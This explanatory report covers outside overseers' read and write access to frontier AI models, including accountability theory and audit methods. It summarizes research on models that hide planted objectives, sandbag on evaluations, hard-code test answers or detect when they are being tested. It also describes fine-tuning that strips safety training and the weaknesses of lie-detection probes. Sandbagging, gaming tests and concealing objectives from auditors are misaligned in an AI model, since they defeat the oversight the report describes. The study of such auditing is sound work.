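# Read-only and write access to frontier AI models for outside overseers

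## What reading and writing a model mean, and the case for read-only oversight

Read-only access to a frontier AI model is permission to inspect the model, the data behind it or its developer's records without changing the model that the public uses. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its release. An overseer is any outside party that examines the model or the company, such as an auditor, a regulator or a researcher.

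Read-only access is meant to let outsiders learn enough to hold a developer to account while the developer continues to decide what its model does. It is not obvious that such access can do both.

### What there is to read

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the fixed numbers in this calculation, set during training. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes afresh for every input.

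A toy unit with two inputs shows the difference between weights and activations. It computes the activation a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. Inputs of 1 and 1 give an activation of 1, but the weights stay the same. A frontier model has billions of weights, and none of them is labeled with its purpose.

Training sets the model's weights. The developer runs the model on examples from the training data, measures how wrong its predictions are (the loss, L), and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The new value of a weight w is its old value minus η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After enough steps, information from the data is spread across the weights. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and comparing two checkpoints can show what a stage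 of training did. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training an existing model further. Users interact with the weights and the developer's settings together. These settings include standing instructions added to each conversation and filters that block certain requests.

Auditors want to look inside models to check companies' claims. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and researchers want to know how the models work and where they fail. Other people depend on the answers without inspecting the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues name users, investors, policymakers and insurers, some of whom exclude all AI-related harm from their policies because they cannot gauge the risk. Legislators have taken an interest too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites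 the FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026 and whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation".

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can examine them with little need for permission, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this among the advantages of open release. The dispute concerns closed models, whose developers choose who sees what. According to Brundage and colleagues, these developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely learns. Brundage and colleagues propose that a small number of experts see a great deal and then report to everyone else. They do not think publishing everything would solve the problem, because many of the details are confidential for good reason and most readers could not interpret them.

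### Read access and write access

The terms "read access" and "write access" come from computer file permissions. On a shared computer, someone with read permission can open a file, but only someone with write permission can save changes to it. A payroll clerk may need to write to the salary file, while an accountant who comes in once a year only needs to read it.

The same division applies to models. Read access is permission to inspect a model, its data or its records without changing the model that users get. Write access is permission to change that model's weights, training or settings. In the toy unit above, someone with read access may learn that the weights are 2 and −1, and someone with write access may change the −1 to 0.

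The comparison with file permissions is imperfect. Anyone who opens a text file can read it, but a file of weights is a long list of numbers, so inspectors get much of their information by running the model on inputs they choose and recording what it computes. File systems often treat running a program as a separate permission, but here running a model counts as reading because it doesn't change the model people use. An overseer might also alter a separate copy that no user interacts with and leave the public version alone.

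Read access also varies widely in depth. At the shallow end of the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors spend a few weeks querying several versions of a model and reading a limited set of company documents. Near the deep end, they spend years with access to the internals of all the models, the training data, and internal messages about safety.

### Accountability, command and steering

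Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces accountability to bookkeeping in the decades after the Norman conquest of England. In 1085 William I required the property holders of his realm to report what they possessed. Today the powerful owe the account. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For AI, the actor is the developer, and the forum could be a regulator, a court, a customer or the press. An inspector either is the forum or supplies it with facts.

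Bovens holds that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, illustrates this with officials who leave their ledgers open on the desk for passers-by to glimpse but have not yet explained anything. A developer that gave an inspector access to its weights and then declined to answer questions would be in much the same position.

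Andreas Schedler's chapter in *The Self-Restraining State* (1999) supplies the other standard two-part definition of accountability. Answerability, in the wording Ackerman quotes, is the duty of officials to inform about what they do and to explain it. Enforcement is the capacity of "accounting agencies" to punish power-holders who have violated their duties. Bovens is less strict about who does the punishing. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements but cannot compel them, so parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens writes of "consequences" instead of sanctions partly to include such bodies. An AI inspector who can only read and report fits easily within his definition, provided that someone further along the chain can act, but fits less well within Schedler's.

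Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, distinguishes the right to punish someone for refusing to explain a decision from the right to punish the decision itself. He thinks accountability strictly requires only the first, though he notes that many definitions, including Schedler's, demand more. An overseer with only that right could penalise a developer for concealing why its model gives certain answers, but could do nothing about the answers. Lindberg adds that there must be some standard of acceptable conduct to judge against. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that auditing needs meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

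Command is the power to decide what a model does over the developer's objection. Bovens separates accountability from control by "straight orders" and directives, because an order does not require anyone to explain or justify anything. Lindberg adds that only someone with discretion can properly be held to account, which excludes anyone who merely carries out another's will. If an inspector rewrites part of a model and the model then does harm, the developer can fairly say that the decision was not its own, and the inspector has become one of the makers of the work they were supposed to examine. This is perhaps the best argument for read-only oversight, and it applies even if inspectors would never abuse their power.

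Steering lies between observation and command. It means changing a developer's decisions without having the right to order them. Effective accountability nearly always involves a little steering, since, as Bovens observes, many actors foresee a bad judgement and adjust their policies in advance. Bovens also lists vetoes among the possible consequences of being held to account, so a forum may block or amend what the actor decided. A regulator with the power to stop a release would be holding the developer to account in Bovens's sense and also, as far as that release goes, commanding it.

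### The argument and its weak points

The case for read-only oversight combines three premises:

1. Detection: inspectors with read access can detect what matters about a model.
2. Answerability: detection makes the developer answerable for what the inspectors found.
3. No command: someone who cannot change the model cannot decide what it does.

Read-only oversight is supposed to make developers accountable, because inspectors can detect problems and developers must answer for them. It is also supposed to leave developers in control of their models, because inspectors have no power of command. Either promise can fail while the other holds. Inspectors might miss important problems, which would leave the developer in control but not accountable. If inspectors turn out to have power of command, the developer may be fully accountable but lose that control.

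The main doubt about detection is that a model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models without the models detecting that they are being watched. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, says that results are hard to extend beyond the exact conditions of the test. Mallen does think evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. Companies can also mislead inspectors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their shallowest kind of audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and say that it cannot detect intentional concealment. In January 2026 they judged that the two deepest kinds,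 which aim to catch deliberate deception, were not yet feasible.

Answerability is doubtful because a developer may be free to ignore the finding, or to choose inspectors who will not press it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". NPR also reported that no law required third-party evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. Ackerman's paper describes an old version of the problem, in which the person checking a road-builder's accounts is a subordinate who needs to stay in the road-builder's favour. Formal authority does not guarantee answerability either. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a survey of the subject in political science, describes parliaments with ample powers of oversight that turn out to be "paper tigers", while journalists with no formal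 powers can end a politician's career. It also treats explanation, debate and consequences as separable, so a developer could explain itself at length without facing any consequences.

Outsiders who cannot edit a model can still get its developer to change it. This complicates the no-command premise, which plausibly holds that people without write access do not decide what a model does. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which evaluators test a model, developers fix it and testing resumes before a decision on release. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British and American government institutes uncovered safety problems that the developers then corrected before release. In each case, the developer made the change because of something an outsider had found. Whether the outsider thereby decided what the model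 does depends on what would have happened if the developer had refused.

Better inspection tools would not remove the tension between making a developer answerable to an overseer and keeping the overseer from commanding it. Heavier consequences make the developer more answerable, but they also make it harder for the developer to ignore what the overseer wants. A developer remains free if nobody heeds the overseer's report, but if a bad report can stop a product launch, the overseer's preferences begin to work like instructions. Lindberg's minimum, under which the overseer may punish a developer only for not answering, reduces this tension but lets the developer explain a bad decision and stick to it.

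### A working test

None of the works above contains a test for telling steering from command in this setting, so this report uses its own. The overseer is steering at most if the developer can refuse a change the overseer wants made to a model, state its reasons, and face no adverse consequence beyond the facts becoming known. If the overseer can attach a further adverse consequence to a refusal, it has some command, and the more severe the consequence, the more command it has.

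Larkspur, an invented company, makes a chat assistant and also sells headphones. An inspector with read access writes 1,000 shopping questions, each describing a pair of headphones from Larkspur and a pair from a rival. The inspector asks each question twice, the second time with the brand names swapped, so that any real difference in quality cancels out. An assistant unaffected by brand would choose the pair labeled Larkspur in about 1,000 of the 2,000 answers. Larkspur's assistant chooses it in 1,400, and the inspector publishes this result in a report.

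Larkspur declines to retrain the assistant and replies, in the same report, that its headphones pair with the assistant automatically and that buyers value this. Some customers leave and a few newspapers criticize the company. All of this happens because people know the facts, so the inspector has at most steered Larkspur. The same would be true if Larkspur gave in to the pressure and retrained the model, because it could have chosen another response, such as labelling its own products in the answers.

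Suppose that public agencies buy only assistants that carry the inspector's certificate, and that the inspector will not sign until the count falls to about 1,000. If Larkspur refuses, it loses its government customers, as well as suffering any embarrassment. The inspector then has command over this part of the model's behaviour without ever having changed a weight. If instead a competition authority read the report and fined Larkspur under a law against favouring one's own products, the authority would hold the command, and the inspector would have supplied the evidence, as Bovens's audit offices do for parliaments. The test therefore has to be applied to each party separately.

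The test is lenient in one respect. Publicity alone might ruin a company that refused, making its right to refuse worth little, but this would still count as steering under the test. The test is stricter about mistakes. If the inspector had miscounted and the true figure were 1,000, Larkspur would be harmed by a false claim, and its reply in the report might be its only protection.

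## Where reading ends and writing begins

The Larkspur inspector could only ask the assistant questions. A developer can grant many other permissions, ranging from looking at a model to changing what every user gets from it. The nine below are in roughly that order. Larkspur's assistant chose the company's own headphones in 1,400 of 2,000 answers, and the inspector now wants to know why.

### Nine permissions

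An inspector with permission to query receives only the assistant's answers. Those were enough to establish the 1,400, but they don't show how the assistant behaves on questions nobody thought to ask. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are too many possible inputs for questioning alone to cover. Among the faults such tests miss, they mention backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only on particular inputs. The inspector's questions normally don't affect users unless the developer trains a later model on them, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't.

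Before producing each fragment of text (a token), a model computes a score for every candidate token. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total turns them into probabilities. If the score for "Larkspur" exceeds one rival's by 0.85 and all other candidates are negligible, the probability of "Larkspur" is 1/(1 + e^−0.85), or about 0.70. An inspector who sees the scores can get this figure from a single run, without changing anything for users, while one who can only query the model has to repeat the question and count the answers. The gain is greatest for rare behaviour, because an answer with a probability of one in a thousand fails to appear in 1,000 repeats about 37% of the time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise expect more accurate estimates from evaluators who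 can see these numbers.

Permission to read activations lets the inspector see the intermediate values behind each answer without changing the model that users interact with. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Questioning can provide evidence against this only by accumulating conversations in which the model did not pander. With the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence against pandering. If one can, the activations contain the information, but the auditor still does not know whether it affects the answers.

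An inspector who receives the weights can run the model anywhere and compute anything about it. The inspector can also edit the weights, since no technical barrier separates reading them from changing them. Casper and colleagues describe a weaker form of access, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their analyses through an interface and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

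A gradient measures how much an output would change if something earlier in the calculation changed slightly. In the toy unit a = 2x₁ − x₂, raising x₁ by 1 raises a by 2, so the gradient of a with respect to x₁ is 2. This is also the weight on x₁, so gradients can reveal weights. Inspectors use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, changing the input in the direction that makes failure more likely instead of guessing. The method is harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts, though approximations exist. Computing gradients does not change the served model.

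A training step involves both reading and writing. Computing the gradient of the loss only reads the model, but storing the adjusted weights writes to it.

The inspector can test a cause by altering activations during a single run. Suppose a classifier has identified an activation that is high when a product carries the Larkspur name. The inspector repeats the 2,000 questions and, partway through each calculation, overwrites that activation with its average value. If the count falls from 1,400 to about 1,000, the activation helps produce the preference. If the count doesn't change, the preference has another source, or at least a second one. The alteration disappears when the run ends, so shoppers who ask questions afterward get the usual calculation.

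The inspector can fine-tune a copy of the model and question it while shoppers go on using the original. This can show what behavior a little further training brings out. If Larkspur says that removing the brand preference would make the assistant's other advice worse, the inspector can test that claim by removing the preference from the copy.

The next permission covers the settings around the model, including its filters and its system prompt (its standing instructions). In a private session, the inspector deletes a line in Larkspur's system prompt about promoting the company's products, and the count drops to 1,000. The preference came from the prompt, so retraining would have been the wrong remedy. If the inspector could make the same deletion in the live service, it would affect every shopper from their next question, even though the model's weights had not changed.

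The final level of access is permission to change the served weights, which lets the overseer edit the product itself. The overseer could learn how real users respond to an edit, but those users would be exposed to it in the meantime. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, contrasts tampering with a jailbreak. In a jailbreak, a user's wording gets past the model's safety training and the effect ends with the session, whereas tampering with the model persists and affects all later users. The paper is concerned with attackers, but an overseer's well-meant edit would persist in the same way.

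### Where the published schemes put fine-tuning

Published schemes group these permissions under broader labels, most of them borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means querying the model, white-box access means full access to its internals, and grey-box access means anything in between. The schemes differ on which label includes fine-tuning.

The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, on which the later schemes draw, defines white-box access in its introduction as the "unrestricted ability to observe a system's internal workings". Its background section then includes the ability to fine-tune the model, which goes beyond observation. The paper also introduced "outside-the-box" access for contextual material such as source code, documentation and training data.

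Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, divide fine-tuning between two levels of access. With grey-box access, an evaluator may fine-tune the model on its own data but must keep the developer's loss function. With white-box access, the evaluator may also use a custom loss function and so decide what counts as an error, for instance by penalising the model whenever it refuses to answer. In the same month, Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access, with source code and documentation, and described white-box access as covering activations, weights and architecture. An appendix to their paper sorts the same permissions differently and lists fine-tuning under "System access". Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so the disagreement can't be due to the two groups not knowing each other's work.

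Only Hurel and colleagues put reading and writing under separate headings. "Model Internals (Read)" covers viewing activations, weights and architecture, and "Model Internals (Write)" covers modifying activations, fine-tuning and changing safety controls. System prompts fall under a third heading, "Configuration".

| Scheme | Version without refusals | Altering activations | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Fine-tuning with the auditor's loss function |
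|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | not placed | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| Charnock and colleagues | black-box | white-box | grey-box | white-box |
| Brundage and colleagues | outside-the-box | not placed | outside-the-box | outside-the-box |
| Hurel and colleagues | not placed | internals (write) | internals (write) | internals (write) |

So a promise of white-box access does not settle whether an auditor may change anything. If Larkspur signed a contract promising it, the inspector could retrain a copy of the model under the 2024 definition, but could only look under the definition Brundage and colleagues use. The ambiguity also matters for regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues complain that it does not say what this means in practice. They propose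 that their grey-box level corresponds to the code's "the state of the art". A developer who accepted that reading would let evaluators alter a copy without necessarily letting them see everything inside the original.

### The copy and the served model

RUSI's division into read and write access sorts permissions by what a malicious evaluator could do with them. That makes sense for security, and Hurel and colleagues rate write access to internals as the riskiest kind. The division is less useful to an overseer and a developer who need to establish who controls the model. For example, it counts altering an activation as writing, even though the change lasts no longer than the run, but treats the system prompt as configuration, even though an edit to the live prompt reaches every user.

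Whether an inspector has command over a model depends on whether they can change the version the company serves or only a copy. If an inspector retrains a copy of Larkspur's assistant to recommend only rival headphones, thousands or perhaps billions of weights change, but shoppers get the same answers as before. If the inspector may delete one line from the live system prompt, the change is far smaller, but it controls what the assistant tells everyone, whether or not Larkspur agrees. Only the second kind of access takes away the discretion that, according to Lindberg, a company must have to be held accountable.

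Other kinds of inspection rely on a similar separation. For their most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues propose destructive testing of hardware samples, in which auditors ruin some chips to check for tampering in the supply. This would not give the auditors control of the data centre.

None of the four schemes includes the separation in its list of access types. Hurel and colleagues come closest, with a table of safeguards that includes "sandboxed fine-tuning", or fine-tuning in an isolated environment. Isolation matters because a copy without its safety training could do harm if it escaped, and a copy that the developer quietly connected to its live service would no longer count as separate.

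Some products also blur the line between reading and writing. Charnock and colleagues point out that customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. When a developer sells fine-tuning, many people routinely use modified copies of the model, so an auditor who fine-tunes a copy is testing something close to the product. The auditor still has no control over the copies customers use, because each one stays as the customer left it.

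### What a changed copy can reveal

Reading alone would be the simpler arrangement if it were enough. For some claims it is not.

Tests of models that refuse harmful requests show most clearly how read-only access can depend on a change to the model. If a model declines 90 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry, evaluators learn how it responds to such questions but very little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the evaluator only queries the model, but the developer has to produce the altered version. According to Brundage and colleagues, some outside evaluators had received helpful-only versions by January 2026, while evaluators rarely if ever received access to model internals.

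Fine-tuning goes further, because it can bring out abilities that a model does not display even when it answers willingly. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a related 2024 result in which a small number of demonstrations recovered capabilities that researchers had deliberately locked. The paper treats this as a weakness in the locks, but auditors can use the same technique to find hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for this purpose, to get a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. However, abilities hidden by ordinary training rather than by deliberate locks may not come back as easily.

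Fine-tuning may also teach the ability it was supposed to uncover. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 problems, and a copy fine-tuned on ten worked examples solves 80 of 100 new problems. The auditor needs to compare this gain with that of a similar model that is not concealing any ability. If the second model goes from 30 to 35 after the same fine-tuning, the ten examples probably did not teach the skill, and the first model probably had it already. If the second model also reaches 80, the skill is easy to acquire, and the first model's gain is not evidence of concealment. A skill that is easy to acquire may matter just as much for public safety as one that was concealed.

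There are few good measurements of how well any of this works. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute on sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A red team prepared ten models, and a single blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming. The blue team could not repeat the task blind once it knew the answers. Even a method that labelled all ten models correctly could have a true accuracy of only about 74%, since a method with that accuracy would still get all ten right about 5% of the time. The paper therefore gives no detection rates, and it warns that methods that succeed after the answers are known might not have succeeded in the blind exercise. Its results can't be used to rank fine-tuning against reading by error rate. For now, the case for fine-tuning rests on the recovery experiments and the logic of the test.

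Testing causal claims also requires intervention, as with the overwritten brand activation, but an inspector can intervene in a private run without changing the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such interventions uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning had missed. These results need careful interpretation, because an inspector can force a model into an internal state that no real input would produce, and a failure found there may never affect a user.

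### When the developer makes the change

Instead of fine-tuning a model itself, an overseer can ask the developer to do it and hand over the results. This keeps the weights with the developer. An outsider starting afresh may also fine-tune the model badly, because fine-tuning depends on settings that, as Casper and colleagues note, developers often choose after weeks or months of testing.

OpenAI gave outside reviewers a limited role in assessing the risks of its gpt-oss model. Brundage and colleagues recount that the company ran its own tests of fine-tuning the model to increase certain dangerous capabilities. Outside reviewers read earlier drafts of the risk assessment and sent criticisms and recommendations. They could object to the design of the experiment, but they did not run it themselves.

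With this substitute, the overseer has to trust the developer's effort. The developer picks η, the size of each training step. If η is close to zero, the "changed" copy is almost identical to the original, and the test will find no hidden ability even if the original has one. A hurried engineer could make this mistake without any dishonesty, and since a negative result suits the company, its staff have little reason to try again. The overseer must also trust that it has seen every run, including the ones that went badly for the developer.

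The auditor could easily check part of this by adding an invented fact to the training examples, such as that the town of Orrin Vale has eleven bridges, and then asking the finished copy about Orrin Vale. If the copy gets it wrong, the training did not work. A right answer shows that it did, but not that the developer started from the right model.

Keeping the test secret from the developer is harder. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer can neither observe nor influence what the auditor does, so that it cannot prepare for the test. But a developer that carries out the fine-tuning sees every example and can infer what the auditor suspects. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal to give auditors full access to mock versions of the model and its data. The auditors build their tests on these, then submit them to run on the real versions. This gives auditors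 more control over the design, but the developer may still see the tests once they are submitted.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor meant to keep a computation private even from the machine's owner, might solve that. OpenMined, whose software supports such arrangements, has tried them with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems outside production. A more conventional option, also in Casper and colleagues' paper, is to have the auditors work on the model at the developer's premises. The auditors would then choose η themselves and see every run, and the weights would not leave the building. However, they would still be using the developer's machines and would have to trust that nobody was monitoring their work.

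## What inspectors find by reading a model, and what they miss

Suppose Larkspur lets its inspector read everything about the assistant but not change anything. The activations can show what the assistant is computing when it recommends headphones. Checkpoints can show when the preference for Larkspur appeared, and the training data may show where it came from.

### Training a probe on activations

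The inspector suspects that the assistant lies about products and wants to spot the lies without researching every pair of headphones. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that makes a prediction from a model's activations. To build one, the inspector collects statements known to be true or false and runs the assistant on each. The inspector records the activations at one layer on the statement's last token, when the model has processed the whole statement, and then fits a formula that converts these activations into a probability that the statement is false.

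With only two activations, a₁ and a₂, the standard formula (logistic regression) is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + v₁a₁ + v₂a₂))

Fitting adjusts the probe's numbers b, v₁ and v₂ until false statements score close to 1 and true ones close to 0. It doesn't change the assistant. If b = −1, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 1, activations of 1 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, while activations of 0 and 0 give 0.27. A real probe may use thousands of activations. Before relying on the probe to judge the assistant's answers, the inspector checks it on statements that weren't used in the fitting.

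Published probes differ mainly in where they take the activations from. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes one that uses activations from the end of a factual statement and another that uses the activations behind the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" The second probe's designers thought a lie might show up more clearly once the model had to assess its own answer.

A probe can easily learn to detect something other than lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) discusses evidence that simple probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated, because they confuse falsehood with the presence of a "not". Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes such fragility to narrow training examples. After training on a wider range of writing styles, Kumar's probes scored between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles that were not in the training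 data. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. These results may not carry over to new reasons for lying, which are probably a bigger change than a new style.

Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 produces many false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest answers. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, it would flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest answers. Fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would be lies, and the inspector would still need another way to tell which ones.

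### Comparing checkpoints and searching the training data

To compare two checkpoints, an inspector starts by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Suppose the toy unit a = 2x₁ − x₂ has weights of 2 and −1 at one checkpoint and 2 and 1 at the next. The inspector can see that only the second weight changed, but not what x₂ stands for. The inspector can learn more by running both checkpoints on the same inputs. Inputs of 3 and 0 give 6 at both checkpoints, while inputs of 3 and 4 give 2 at the first and 10 at the second. If the large differences in the real model appear only when a question mentions Larkspur, the training between the two checkpoints probably changed how the model treats the brand.

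*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists weight comparison among the methods open to an investigator with full access, but doesn't test how well it works. There is some evidence that comparing activations helps. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. But fine-tuning on a single subject changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A behaviour that emerged gradually throughout training could be much harder to find this way.

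An inspector who finds a suspicious answer can search the training data for its source, using keywords or semantic search, which finds passages with a similar meaning even when the wording differs. A more ambitious method, training-data attribution, estimates how much each example contributed to a given answer. Its simplest form follows from the training rule. A training step on one example changes the weights by −η × g, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss on that example. If h is the gradient of the loss on the suspicious answer, the same step changes that loss by about −η × (g·h), where g·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. With g = (1, 2), h = (3, 1) and η = 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.05, so training on the example made the answer more likely.

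If the highest-scoring examples are 4,000 headphone reviews from Larkspur's own marketing department, the inspector has a good lead but not proof, because the score is an approximation and the assistant might have learned the same preference from other text. To confirm the lead, someone would have to train a copy of the assistant without the reviews.

### An audit with a known answer

An ordinary audit can't show how well these methods work, because nobody knows what the auditors should have found. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by planting an objective in a model and asking four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it.

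The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during a common stage of training. Developers adjust the language model to earn higher scores, so flaws in the scoring can cause recurring flaws in its answers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues planted the objective. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so. One of the invented biases was a severe penalty for answers admitting that flaws in training might have affected a model's behaviour, so secrecy was part of the objective.

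Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* contrasts a successful team, which had the model's weights and training data, with the team that failed, which could only query the model. The team that failed missed the common cause of the model's odd habits. Someone who sees the model put chocolate in a recipe and make an unnecessary film recommendation has little reason to connect the two, but a few of the invented documents in the training data would explain both.

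The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its failure doesn't show that inspectors need access to a model's internals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. One losing team is also very little evidence about what querying can do, and Marks and colleagues did extract some information with unusual prompts. When they had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, and when they had it continue a text about the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did.

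Those prompts failed in the replication, which Sheshadri and colleagues built on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. After it was trained to resist questioning, the model almost never revealed the objective. The researchers did find a trace of the objective with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features that people can sometimes interpret. One feature was active when the model exploited several quite different biases, but it also responded to chemistry terms. The researchers ran no auditing game of their own, so they could not say whether an auditor would have recognized the feature's significance.

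### Tests on more models

Unlike human teams, AI investigators can play the same auditing game blind many times, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had them replay the game from Marks and colleagues. With chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data, a single investigator found the objective 13% of the time. Many investigators stuck to an early idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning, which suggests that the model's internals contributed something beyond the training data. But the researchers had used this game to develop the investigator, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

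*AuditBench* found less benefit from reading internals. It tested 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring one country's interests or flattering only a particular company's staff. An AI investigator tried each set of tools 16 times on every model and had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which gave the model varied prompts as plain text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The three best querying tools all outperformed every tool that read or altered activations. On average, the activation tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but they slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession.

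The investigator was part of the problem. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between surfacing evidence and using it. A human expert might have followed the clue, so the results may understate what the tools can do.

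None of the tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data, so it contradicts the 2025 game less directly than it may seem to. An auditor who is only allowed to send messages and read replies also couldn't use its best querying tools.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows how much harder inspection becomes when harmless models are mixed in with suspicious ones. Before the blue team could fine-tune anything, it spent up to 160 person-hours on five models, two of which were hiding abilities. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. If those results had been used to make public accusations, three of the four would have been unfair to the developer. Probes correctly flagged one model that was hiding abilities, but they also reacted to odd, harmless behavior in other models, and the team struggled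 to decide which warnings to believe. Permission to fine-tune raised the number of correct classifications to only two out of five.

### How far queries can replace access

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, by Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho, argues that developers and auditors, who usually negotiate only over access, should also negotiate over the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. The researchers varied all three together on three audit tasks. For each combination, they trained a probe with only those resources, repeated the run 64 times with different random choices, and recorded how well the probe did. Access ranged from the model's answer alone, to its scores, to increasing numbers of its layers. They measured computing power by the number of adjustable values in the probe.

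The first task was to measure unfairness. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group of applicants and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and used a probe to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. The number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone.

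The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor asks about one applicant, and the developer returns the model's response to a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. With access to only the decision, the probe did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding access to the score and then the layers raised the AUROC by about 0.19 in total, averaged over large and small budgets. An average near 0.7 would still leave an auditor wrong quite often. An auditor who held the weights could rerun the query and would not need a probe.

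For the third task, the probes had to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models told these lies in conversations where they had hidden instructions to deceive. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on lies that arose in other ways, such as when a model denies knowing something because the user has mentioned a harmful purpose.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
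|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (fall in error) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped responses (rise in AUROC) | about 0.19 in total | helps up to about 100 per model | rarely helps |
| Familiar lies (rise in AUROC) | 0.13 from the first layer seen, 0.01 or less from each further one | 0.17 without layers, 0.06 with them | 0.035 at most |
| Unfamiliar lies (change in AUROC) | helps on some lies, hurts on others | falls by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when layers are visible | rises by 0.030 |

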